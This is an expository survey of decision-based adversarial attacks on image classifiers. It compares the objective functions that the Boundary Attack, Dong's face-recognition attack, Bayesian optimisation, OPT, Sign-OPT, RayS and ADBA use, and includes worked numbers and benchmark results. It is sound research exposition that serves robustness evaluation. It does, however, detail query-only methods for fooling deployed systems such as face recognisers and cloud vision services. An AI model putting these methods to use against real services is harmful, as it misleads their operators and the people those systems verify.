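# Objective functions for decision-based adversarial attacks: trading success against perturbation size

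## What the attacker sees and what the attacker wants

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are now neural networks that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding the alteration, called a perturbation. In a decision-based (or hard-label) attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and sees only the label it returns for each, not how close the input was to getting a different label.

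To compare attempts, a decision-based attacker needs an objective function, a rule that assigns each attempt a number for the search to raise or lower. That number can depend only on whether the label changed as the attacker wanted and how large the perturbation was. Changing the label conflicts with keeping the perturbation small, because a big enough change to a picture will nearly always produce some wrong label, while a tiny one usually won't.

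*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the term "decision-based". Its opening example is VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, which may correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. A person often can't see the difference between the two photographs.

### Gradients, scores, labels

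A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Inception v3, one of the networks that Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, takes 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. The network uses the list $x$ to compute a raw score for each class $i$, called the logit $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest value.

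An attacker's level of access determines how much of this computation they can observe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture. This attacker can use the network's parameters to calculate gradients, which show how fast the "bus" score would rise or fall if each pixel of the tiger cat got slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), calculates the gradient once, then makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, depending on the gradient's sign at that pixel.

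A black-box attacker can only send queries. In the score-based version the model returns its scores, say 0.91 for "tiger cat" and 0.020 for "bus". The attacker brightens a patch of the picture, queries again and reads 0.021. That is a small step in the right direction, and enough such comparisons add up to an estimate of the gradient. In the decision-based version both queries return "tiger cat", and the attacker has learned almost nothing. (There is a way round the target model altogether, the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks that one with full access, and hopes the result carries over.)

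The reason to study the setting that gives the attacker the least information is practical. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points to cloud vision services and biometric recognisers, which often give outside users only the final decision. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack against two commercial Clarifai systems, which identify brands and celebrities. They also state that real applications rarely expose scores, but they cite no survey, and Vassilev and colleagues describe cloud services that return either labels or confidences. An argument that seems to me at least as strong comes from the defender's side.

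Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a service can weaken a score-based attack by truncating the probabilities it returns or adding noise to them. Neither measure affects an attacker who doesn't use the probabilities.

The decision-based attacker needs many queries to achieve this independence. Lee and colleagues say an attack can take up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, while Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The figures are hard to compare because the number of queries depends on how small a perturbation the attacker requires. The setting has hardly changed since 2017. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still assumes an attacker who gets the top label but no probabilities, parameters or gradients.

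### Success and size

Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attacker submits $x+\delta$. The success indicator is

$$s(\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C(x+\delta)\neq y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) use the same function, written $\phi$, in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. This version is untargeted, so any wrong label satisfies it. A targeted attacker replaces the condition with $C(x+\delta)=t$ for one chosen label $t$. Other yes-or-no tests would also work. Brendel and colleagues mention requiring that the correct label fall outside the model's top few guesses or, for speech recognition, using a criterion on the word-error rate.

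The perturbation size $\rho(\delta)$ is the length of the change, and there are several ways to measure length. Take a picture of four grey pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, and suppose the attacker changes it to 0.53, 0.20, 0.76 and 0.40. Then $\delta=(0.03,\,0,\,-0.04,\,0)$, and the four usual measures give four different sizes:

| Measure | What it computes | Here | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
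| L∞ | largest change to any pixel | $\max(0.03,\,0.04)$ | 0.04 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}$ | 0.05 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | $0.03+0.04$ | 0.07 |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | two pixels differ | 2 |

L1 and L2 are both p-norms, $\|\delta\|_p=\left(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, and L∞ is the limit as $p$ grows. L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count at two. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs. They decline to say which measure is best because they consider none a perfect match for human perception. A value of $\rho$ means little unless the reader knows the norm, since shifting all four pixels by 0.04 would leave the L∞ size unchanged but raise the L2 size to 0.08.

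The attacker made the change, so they can compute $\rho$ exactly without querying the model. Learning $s$ takes a query, which returns one bit.

### Two ways to state the goal

The minimum-size attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \rho(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(\delta)=1,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The last condition only keeps the result a valid picture, with $n$ the number of values in it. The fixed-budget attack sets a limit $\varepsilon$ in advance and accepts anything under it:

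$$\text{find } \delta\quad\text{such that}\quad s(\delta)=1,\quad \rho(\delta)\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

Papers use different names for the same two attack goals. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget", while *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "optimized" and "constrained" perturbations.

An exact solution to the minimum-size problem also solves the fixed-budget problem for every budget. If the smallest successful change to a picture has size 0.03, an attacker can succeed on that picture only with a budget of at least 0.03. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as a reason to prefer minimum-size attacks when measuring a model's robustness, because one run per picture gives the model's accuracy at any budget chosen later. The search is harder,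 though, because the attack must find the smallest successful change instead of any successful change within the budget.

With scores, a fixed-budget attacker can keep raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer after the first success. An attacker who sees only labels can't observe that confidence, so the search can stop at the first success. Perhaps for that reason, decision-based attacks usually minimise perturbation size instead. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) formulates them this way in general and describes the typical method, which starts from an input that already fools the model, however far it is from the original, and shrinks the distance. Score-based attacks typically start at the original picture and move outward. In practice, attacks can also combine the two goals. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) minimises size but counts a run as successful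 if the final size is at most $\varepsilon$ within a budget of between 500 and 5,000 queries.

### The penalty that works when scores are visible

Even a white-box attacker can't run gradient descent on the minimum-size problem as it stands, because the condition $s=1$ is not differentiable. Carlini and Wagner got round this by replacing the condition with a function $f$ of the model's scores that is zero or below exactly when the attack succeeds, and adding it to the size:

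$$\min_{\delta}\ \rho(\delta)+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad c>0 .$$

Their paper deals with targeted attacks. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, give the untargeted counterpart, which in its simplest form is

$$f(x+\delta)=\max\Big\{Z(x+\delta)_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z(x+\delta)_i,\ 0\Big\}.$$

This is the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. As the margin shrinks, $f$ falls, reaching zero when the two scores are equal.

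Suppose an image has one pixel, and the correct class leads by 0.6 and loses 2 units of lead for each unit of brightening, so the label flips at $\delta=0.3$. Before the flip, the objective is $\delta+c(0.6-2\delta)$, with slope $1-2c$. If $c=1$, the slope is $-1$, and gradient descent increases $\delta$ to 0.3. It stops there because only the size term remains beyond the flip, and its slope is positive. If $c=0.25$, the slope before the flip is $0.5$, so the search stays at $\delta=0$ and the attack fails.

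The same thing happened on real networks. Carlini and Wagner tried values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and it always succeeded with $c$ above 1 but made larger perturbations than necessary. They chose the smallest $c$ that succeeds, using a modified binary search to look for it. That choice came within 5% of the best result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

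They also compared seven versions of $f$, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Two of the weak versions did poorly because they depend on the softmax probability of the target class, which is almost flat around an ordinary picture. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the search moving (about a million, on average, for one of these versions) was far too large a few steps later, and perturbation size then no longer influenced the search. The penalty method therefore struggled with a nearly flat loss even when the attacker could see every score and gradient, which bears directly on the label-only case.

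### What replacing scores with labels does to it

With labels only, the loss is exactly flat. Cheng and colleagues make the point by substituting the label for the logits in the formula for $f$. A label amounts to a list with a 1 for the returned class and 0 for all the others. While the model still answers correctly, the lead is $1-0=1$; once it answers wrongly, the lead is $-1$, which the formula cuts off at 0. In other words $f$ has become $1-s$, and the whole objective reads

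$$\rho(\delta)+c\,(1-s(\delta)).$$

Their figure plots the loss for a small three-layer network with two input dimensions, few enough to show the surface. The loss computed from the logits is continuous, and a search can follow it downhill. The loss computed from the labels is flat except for vertical drops where the label changes. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the drops.

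Estimating the gradient with small probes, as a score-based attacker does, fails for the same reason. In the one-pixel picture, a probe of 0.001 from the starting point lowers the lead from 0.6 to 0.598, which gives the correct slope of $-2$. The label version returns 1 both times, so the estimate is zero. The estimate is nonzero only when the probe crosses the point where the label flips, and it is then $-1/0.001=-1000$, which depends on the width of the probe and not on the model's sensitivity.

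With $c=1$, the label version of the one-pixel objective starts at 1, rises to nearly 1.3 just before the label flips, drops to 0.3, and then rises again. Its minimum is still at the smallest successful change. But everywhere except at the drop, the slope comes only from the size term, so gradient descent moves toward the original picture and stays there if it started there. From a successful change of 0.5, it moves back toward 0.3, steps over the drop because the gradient doesn't reflect it, and continues to zero.

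This obstacle also arises when training classifiers with the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. *Curriculum Loss* (2019) describes the gradient of this loss as zero almost everywhere except at the breaking point. The remedy there is a substitute loss with a usable slope, built from the margin by which the model gets each case right or wrong. Carlini and Wagner's $f$ works in the same way, but a decision-based attacker can't use it because the model's output doesn't include the margin.

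Cheng and colleagues concluded that optimising the terraced function directly is "almost impossible" in high dimensions. They did not conclude this about label-only attacks in general, and they acknowledge that the random walk of Brendel and colleagues had already found perturbations comparable in size to white-box ones, though it needed a great many queries. A label-only attacker can replace the penalty that suited a white-box search with a different objective. That objective has to be computed from $s$ and $\rho$, and it has to rank attempts that return the same label.

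## Success as a strict condition

The label-only penalty $\rho(\delta)+c\,(1-s(\delta))$ charges every failed attempt a fixed price $c$, so a search will give up a success if that saves enough perturbation. An attacker can rule out this exchange by ranking every success above every failure and using size only to choose between successes. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, do this by giving failure an infinite loss:

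$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}\rho(\delta) & \text{if } s(\delta)=1\\ +\infty & \text{if } s(\delta)=0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose three attempts have L2 sizes 0.1, 3 and 9, and only the last two change the label. The three losses are infinity, 3 and 9, so the attacker keeps the second attempt. Squaring the sizes changes the losses to infinity, 9 and 81, and the attacker still keeps the second. Any rescaling of $\rho$ that preserves the order of sizes leaves every comparison unchanged, and the attacker has no constant to tune.

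### The limit of a growing penalty

As $c$ grows, the ordinary penalty approaches the infinite loss, because the loss for a successful perturbation stays at $\rho(\delta)$ while the loss for a failed one increases without bound. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, use the finite form and require only that the multiplier be "a very large number".

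How large the failure penalty $c$ must be depends on what the attacker wants to preserve. Let $\rho^*$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The penalty formula gives the unchanged image a value of $c$, since the perturbation size is zero and the attack fails, and no other failure has a lower value. The smallest successful perturbation has value $\rho^*$, so it minimizes the formula if $c>\rho^*$, while the unchanged image does if $c<\rho^*$.

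Ranking every success above every failure requires a larger $c$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of $n$ values has an L2 size of at most $\sqrt n$, which is about 518 for the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input. Any $c$ above 518 therefore ranks every success above every failure, just as an infinite $c$ would.

A search that starts from a success and accepts only reductions in loss can use a finite penalty $c$ for failure instead of an infinite loss. A failed candidate has a loss of at least $c$, so the search rejects it whenever $c$ is at least the size of the current successful perturbation. In the one-pixel picture, where the label flips at 0.3, suppose the current success is at 0.5 and the attacker tries 0.25. With $c=1$, the candidate's loss is 1.25 and the search rejects it, as it would under the infinite loss. With $c=0.2$, the loss is 0.45, so the search accepts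 the candidate and replaces a success with a failure.

The finite and infinite versions still differ in how they rank two failed perturbations. The infinite loss is the same for both, while the finite loss is lower for the smaller one, which doesn't help an attacker who has yet to succeed.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues had already built a search on the strict condition in 2017. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk that never accepts a failure. Write $r$ for the L2 distance between the current picture and the original. The attack runs as follows:

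1. The attacker draws every pixel value at random and queries the model, repeating this until the label is wrong. (A targeted attacker starts from a picture of the target class.)
2. The attacker adds random noise whose length is a small fraction $a$ of $r$, then adjusts the result so that it lies at distance $r$ from the original again. This is a sideways step, and it leaves the perturbation size unchanged.
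3. The attacker queries the new picture. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the picture straight towards the original by a fraction $b$ of $r$ and queries again.
4. If the label is wrong after both moves, the attacker keeps the new picture, whose distance is now $(1-b)r$. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the previous picture and draws new noise.

An attack that only moved inward would get stuck at the first point where the straight line to the original crosses the decision boundary. The sideways steps let the picture move along the boundary to places where it can get closer to the original.

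The attack sets $a$ and $b$ from the share of attempts that succeed. Near the boundary, a small enough step makes it look flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the side with the wrong label. If the share falls well below 50%, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, and the attack reduces $a$. If the share is near 50% or higher, the attack increases $a$. It adjusts the inward fraction $b$ in the same way, using a separate success rate, though Brendel and colleagues give no target for that rate. The boundary typically looks flatter as the picture approaches the original, so $b$ has to shrink for the attack to make progress. The attack has converged when $b$ approaches zero.

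If $b$ stayed at 1%, about 460 accepted steps would cut the distance to a hundredth of its starting value. Real runs take far longer because $b$ shrinks and the attack rejects many steps based on the model's output. On ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per picture over 20 pictures. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues point out that the Boundary Attack reaches an imperceptible change long before it converges.

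With that many queries, its perturbations were about as small as those of attacks that use gradients. On 250 ImageNet pictures, its median squared perturbation on ResNet-50 was $1.0\times10^{-7}$ per pixel value, compared with $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool and $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The starting point mattered little in the one example shown, where ten runs on the same picture ended in two minima at similar distances.

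The search never uses gradients, so hiding them shouldn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested this on networks trained with defensive distillation, which leaves their gradients close to zero. The fast gradient sign method failed completely against these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Its median squared perturbation rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it more than doubled, which means the perturbation's length grew by about 50%. They conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness, but the MNIST result supports this better than the CIFAR-10 result does.

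### Better steps under the same objective

Dong and colleagues kept the strict condition and changed the way the attack proposes its next step. Their search is an evolution strategy with one parent and one offspring. In each round it draws random noise $z$, shrinks the current perturbation slightly, and tests

$$\delta'=(1-\mu)\,\delta+z .$$

The search replaces $\delta$ with $\delta'$ if $L(\delta')<L(\delta)$. Otherwise it keeps $\delta$ and draws again. A failed candidate has infinite loss, so it never replaces $\delta$, whose loss is finite from the start.

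The shrinking factor is there because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A random direction in such a space is almost perpendicular to $\delta$, so adding noise makes the perturbation longer. If $\delta$ has length 10 and the noise is a perpendicular step of length 1, the new length is $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. The search would reject that candidate even if the label were still wrong. For noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in all $n$ coordinates, and $n$ large, Dong and colleagues bound the chance of an improvement without shrinking:

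$$P\big(L(\delta+z)<L(\delta)\big)\le\frac{4\,\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2n^2}.$$

An attacker would therefore need at least on the order of $n^2$ tries for each improvement. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is very loose for Gaussian noise, so the true chance of an improvement is much lower.

If $\mu$ is too large, most candidates fail, and if it is too small, the successful ones barely reduce the perturbation size. The attack adjusts $\mu$ with the "1/5th success rule", an old method from evolution strategies that multiplies $\mu$ by $\exp(P-1/5)$, where $P$ is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. If half of them succeeded, $\mu$ rises by 35%, and if none did, it falls by 18%.

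The attack also changes the noise in three ways. It draws the noise on a coarse 45 by 45 grid and enlarges it to the full 112 by 112 pixels, which reduces the search space from 37,632 dimensions to 6,075. It varies only one coordinate in twenty at a time. It also adjusts which coordinates it favours, and how much it varies them, based on past successes.

The main test used pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. In one version, the attacker altered a photograph so that ArcFace, a face-recognition model, no longer matched it to another photograph of the same person. After 5,000 queries, the mean squared change was 0.00015, compared with 0.016 for the Boundary Attack, or root-mean-square changes of about 0.012 and 0.13 per pixel value. After 100,000 queries, the mean squared changes were $1.6\times10^{-5}$ and $2.3\times10^{-5}$, respectively.

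Both attacks minimise perturbation size under the same strict condition, so the hundredfold gap at 5,000 queries came from the proposals. The coarse grid seems to have contributed most. Against another model, SphereFace, a version with none of the three changes reached $2.6\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 queries. Adding the two coordinate methods reduced that to $1.7\times10^{-4}$, and the complete attack, which also uses the coarse grid, reached $3.4\times10^{-5}$.

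Dong and colleagues also compared their attack with PGD, a white-box gradient attack, on a third face model. Their attack found smaller perturbations on average ($1.1\times10^{-5}$ against $1.7\times10^{-5}$). This shows that a strict condition can produce very small perturbations when queries are plentiful. It doesn't show that labels are as useful as gradients, because PGD normally works within a fixed perturbation budget, and they used a binary search to make it find a minimum size.

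### A success in hand

Both searches keep a working adversarial example from the first accepted picture onwards, and its perturbation never grows. The attacker can then stop at any query and use the current picture. Every attack in Dong and colleagues' comparison returns a success, so they compare attacks by perturbation size alone.

The drawback of a strict condition is that the attacker has to find a success before the search can begin. The loss is infinite at a failed starting point, and adding random noise would usually leave it infinite, since Dong and colleagues note that such noise rarely changes the label of an ordinary picture. An untargeted attacker can start from an image of random pixels instead, but that image is far from the original. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* states that random starting directions often lie far from the decision boundary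 and are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries.

A second drawback is that the strict condition discards any information a failed query might give about the boundary, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both have infinite loss. In the Boundary Attack, failures affect later steps only through the success rates that set $a$ and $b$. Dong's attack likewise uses successes to update its preferred coordinates and failures only to adjust $\mu$. This wastes many queries, since fewer than 30% succeeded in Li and colleagues' tests of attacks of this kind. HopSkipJump, a successor to the Boundary Attack, does use failed queries, combining them with successful ones to estimate the direction of the boundary.

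### Size as the limit

The fixed-budget attack makes perturbation size the strict condition instead of success. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) allows only perturbations with $\rho(\delta)\le\varepsilon$ and maximises $s(\delta)-1$, which is 0 for a success and $-1$ for a failure.

An infinite loss can also express this constraint, this time applied when the perturbation exceeds $\varepsilon$. Zheng and colleagues use such a term in their general formula for score-based attacks. Reducing $c$ to zero in the penalty formula would not produce this constraint, because the unchanged image would then minimize the objective.

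The search stops at the first 0, so until then every result it has is $-1$. An accept-or-reject loop would have nothing to compare. Shukla and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the objective from past queries and uses it to choose the next one. For every untested $\delta$ the model supplies a predicted value and a standard deviation $\tau(\delta)$ that expresses its uncertainty. The attack queries the point with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far. If all results are $-1$ and the model also predicts $-1$ at a new point, then, with $h$ for the unknown value there, the expected improvement is

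$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h+1,\,0)\big]=\frac{\tau(\delta)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\tau(\delta).$$

Uncertainty is low near points the attacker has already tried, so the attacker makes the next query somewhere else. Failed queries therefore guide the search away from explored areas, but they don't indicate which direction to search in.

Spreading queries out like this is infeasible in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour picture. Shukla and colleagues therefore search a space of at most a few hundred dimensions per colour channel (972 in total in their ResNet-50 example). For an L2 limit, they build the perturbation from low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across the picture. For an L∞ limit, they choose a coarse perturbation and enlarge it so that whole blocks of pixels change by the same amount. Each method preserves the norm it is paired with, so the attack can enforce the limit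 in the small space before constructing the full perturbation.

With a limit of 0.05 in L∞ and 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50. The successful runs took 46 queries on average. Sign-OPT, an attack that minimises the distance to the decision boundary, succeeded on 10.3%. The L2 results on the same network include the Boundary Attack:

| Success rate within 1,000 queries | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=10$ | $\varepsilon=20$ |
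|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
| Sign-OPT | 13.7% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Sign-OPT with low-frequency waves | 14.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

The smaller search space accounts for much of the advantage. Giving Sign-OPT the same kind of low-frequency space closes about half of the gap at $\varepsilon=20$, and nearly all of the gap on a second network, VGG16 (70.8% against 72.0%). When Shukla and colleagues replaced the waves with random vectors in their own attack, its success rate on ResNet-50 dropped from 66.7% to 33.3%. The most consistent benefit of Bayesian optimisation is speed. Its successful runs at this limit averaged about 50 queries on both networks, compared with about 900 for the modified Sign-OPT.

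The comparison also favors an attack that starts inside the limit. The Boundary Attack has an adversarial example almost immediately, but it counts as a success here only once the perturbation is smaller than $\varepsilon$, which often takes more than 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that existing attacks can come close to their method's success rate when given 50,000 to 100,000 queries or more. A fixed-budget run that fails ends with no adversarial example, while a Boundary Attack that misses the limit still ends with one whose perturbation is too large.

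### How later attacks compare

These results date from 2017–2021, and later attacks have surpassed them. Li and colleagues kept a very large penalty for failure and improved the proposals by learning from all past queries. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries per picture, their mean L2 perturbation size was 6.2, compared with 8.2 for Dong's attack and 12.0 for HopSkipJump. They claim a lead of at least 24% over the second-best method, which they identify as Dong's, but in their own results on VGG-16, SurFree was second and less than 10% behind. Li's and Dong's attacks both use a strict condition, and both beat the more elaborate HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, so the condition was not the reason the Boundary Attack was slow.

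*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* attributes the slowness to sampling randomly and ignoring past queries. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, success rates and query efficiency improved from 2017 to 2022. The best decision-based attack there was CISA, which gets approximate gradients from a substitute model. The best random-search method was RayS, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

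Accept-or-reject searches are still used for perturbations that change few pixels. *RLGPA* (2026) describes two such attacks, Pointwise and SparseEvo, which start from a misclassified image and restore original pixels as long as the label stays wrong. For L2 and L∞ perturbations, the newer attacks in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* instead search over directions and score each one by the distance along it at which the label changes.

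## Distance to the decision boundary as the objective

A perturbation has a direction and a length. Once the attacker fixes a direction $\theta$, the only choice left is how far to go, and the shortest successful length gives that direction a score:

$$g(\theta)=\inf\Big\{\lambda>0:\ s\Big(\lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)=1\Big\},\qquad g(\theta)=+\infty\ \text{ if no such }\lambda\text{ exists.}$$

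This is the boundary distance along $\theta$. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the attacker search for the direction with the smallest $g$. The form above, including the infinite value, follows *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. The infimum (inf) is the lower end of the set of successful lengths. The definition uses it instead of a minimum because the label may still be correct exactly on the boundary.

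The definition of $g$ already requires success, so the attack only has to minimise size. The minimum of $g$ is the size of the smallest successful perturbation, because every successful perturbation lies on some ray from the original image, and $g$ for that ray is no larger than the perturbation's size. The norm in the formula must be the one used to measure size.

If a picture has two pixels, both at 0.2, and its label changes once the first has brightened by 0.3, then brightening only that pixel gives $g=0.3$. A direction at an angle $\varphi$ to this one has $g=0.3/\cos\varphi$ in L2, which is 0.35 at 30 degrees and 0.6 at 60 degrees. So $g$ falls steadily as the direction improves, whereas the label-only penalty was flat. Beyond about 69 degrees, the second pixel passes 1 before the first has brightened enough, so no valid picture in that direction has the wrong label and $g$ is infinite.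 Only directions that never succeed have an infinite loss here, whereas the strict condition gave one to every failed attempt.

### The price of one value

The model doesn't return $g$, so the attacker has to find it by binary search. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 succeeds along some ray and the true boundary distance is 0.3. The attacker queries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The label is correct at 0.25, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. It is wrong at 0.375 and at 0.3125, which leaves 0.25 to 0.3125. Each query halves the bracket, and after ten it runs from 0.2998 to 0.3008, a width of $1/1024$, just under a tolerance of 0.001. The attacker keeps the upper end because it is a confirmed success.

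A score-based attacker gets a value of the loss from a single query, but evaluating $g$ once takes ten, and a search needs many evaluations. For an image of 268,203 numbers, estimating the slope of $g$ one coordinate at a time would take about 2.7 million queries for a single step.

Halving also assumes that the label changes only once inside the bracket. Suppose the label is wrong between 0.3 and 0.4, correct again after that, and wrong from 0.8 onwards. The first query, at 0.5, returns the correct label, so the search discards the lower half and ends at 0.8, which is still a success, but $g$ is 0.3. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in a footnote in *SIGN-OPT* that binary search works only in a small local region. The general remedy is to move outwards in small steps until the label changes, then halve within the last step. This can still miss a pocket of wrong labels thinner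 than the step.

### From differences to signs

OPT, the attack in the 2018 paper, estimates the slope of $g$ from a few random probes. For a random Gaussian vector $u$ and a small number $\beta$, set to 0.005, it computes

$$\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u .$$

If turning towards $u$ increases the distance to the boundary, the fraction is positive and the attack turns $\theta$ the other way. One probe is very noisy in high dimensions, so OPT averages 20 of them, then tries several step sizes and picks one that reduces the distance.

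Twenty probes require 21 values of $g$, or 210 queries if each value takes ten. OPT saves some of these queries by starting each search near the previous value and widening the bracket in steps of 1%. But each value must be more precise because dividing by $\beta$ magnifies errors. Two values each accurate to 0.001 can give a difference that is off by 0.001, and dividing by 0.005 turns this into an error of 0.2 in the slope. Cheng and colleagues say in the Sign-OPT paper that one evaluation takes tens of queries.

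OPT did better than the Boundary Attack's random walk. On ResNet-50, its mean L2 perturbation was 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 6.0 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. With roughly twice as many queries, the figures were 3.1 and 3.8, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.9. The claimed three- to fourfold reduction in queries fits the MNIST results best. In a targeted test on CIFAR-10, with about 141,000 queries each, OPT's perturbation was slightly larger than the Boundary Attack's (0.237 against 0.221). Cheng and colleagues also attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradient even for an attacker with full access. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, OPT reached a mean perturbation of 0.17 after about 30,000 queries.

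Sign-OPT removes most of the binary searches. The attacker already knows $g(\theta)$ and wants to know whether a slightly different direction is better. One query at the old distance along the new direction tells them:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the label there is still correct}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong label proves that the new boundary distance is no larger than the old one. A correct label is slightly weaker evidence that the distance grew, because the ray may have crossed a wrongly labeled region earlier. The attack multiplies each random vector by the inferred sign of the change in distance, adds up 200 of these signed vectors, and moves $\theta$ against the sum. It runs a binary search only for the step itself, to find the new value of $g$. The attacker doesn't learn the size of each change but can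 test many more directions with the same number of queries.

On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reached an L2 perturbation size of 3.0 after 30,000 queries, while OPT was at 16.8 and the Boundary Attack at 17.4. After 160,000 queries, the sizes were 1.2, 4.3 and 4.6. (The paper's table calls these averages and its text calls them medians. Medians seem more likely, because exactly half of the pictures were within 3.0 when Sign-OPT's figure was 2.99.) At 4,000 queries, however, Sign-OPT was at 23.2, behind a biased version of the Boundary Attack at 16.7.

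The paper also reports that Sign-OPT beat Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, with 0.13 against 0.25. That comparison is doubtful because in the 2018 paper, the same white-box attack averaged 0.10 on a network with the same design and accuracy, with the penalty constant tuned for each image.

### Searching over signs alone

RayS, from 2020, does not estimate gradients. It measures perturbations in L∞ and considers only directions in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, so every pixel value changes by the same amount and the search is only over which values go up and which go down. If the model were linear, the smallest L∞ perturbation would have this form, since each pixel should move as far as allowed in whichever direction helps. The justification for real networks is less clear. *ADBA*, by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, describes the restriction as proved by earlier work, while *Low-Cost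 Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calls it an empirical observation.

An image with 150,528 values still has $2^{150528}$ such directions, so RayS flips signs in blocks, starting with large ones. It sets all entries to $+1$ and finds $g$. It then splits the list of entries into two halves, flips the signs in one half, and keeps the change if $g$ falls. After trying the other half, it moves on to quarters, eighths and so on. The first ten levels contain 2,046 blocks. Neighbouring pixels often need to move in the same direction, so flipping large blocks can lower $g$ early in the search.

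A search like this doesn't need $g$ for a candidate that is worse than the current best. The attacker can query each candidate once at the current best distance and drop it if the label is still correct. Only the remaining candidates need the ten-query binary search. RayS is limited to untargeted L∞ attacks.

Wang and colleagues noticed that an exact distance is unnecessary even for the candidates that pass. Their attack, ADBA, appeared in 2024 and at AAAI in 2025. It uses the same blocks and all-ones start as RayS, but flips two neighbouring blocks separately to make two candidates, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and compares them.

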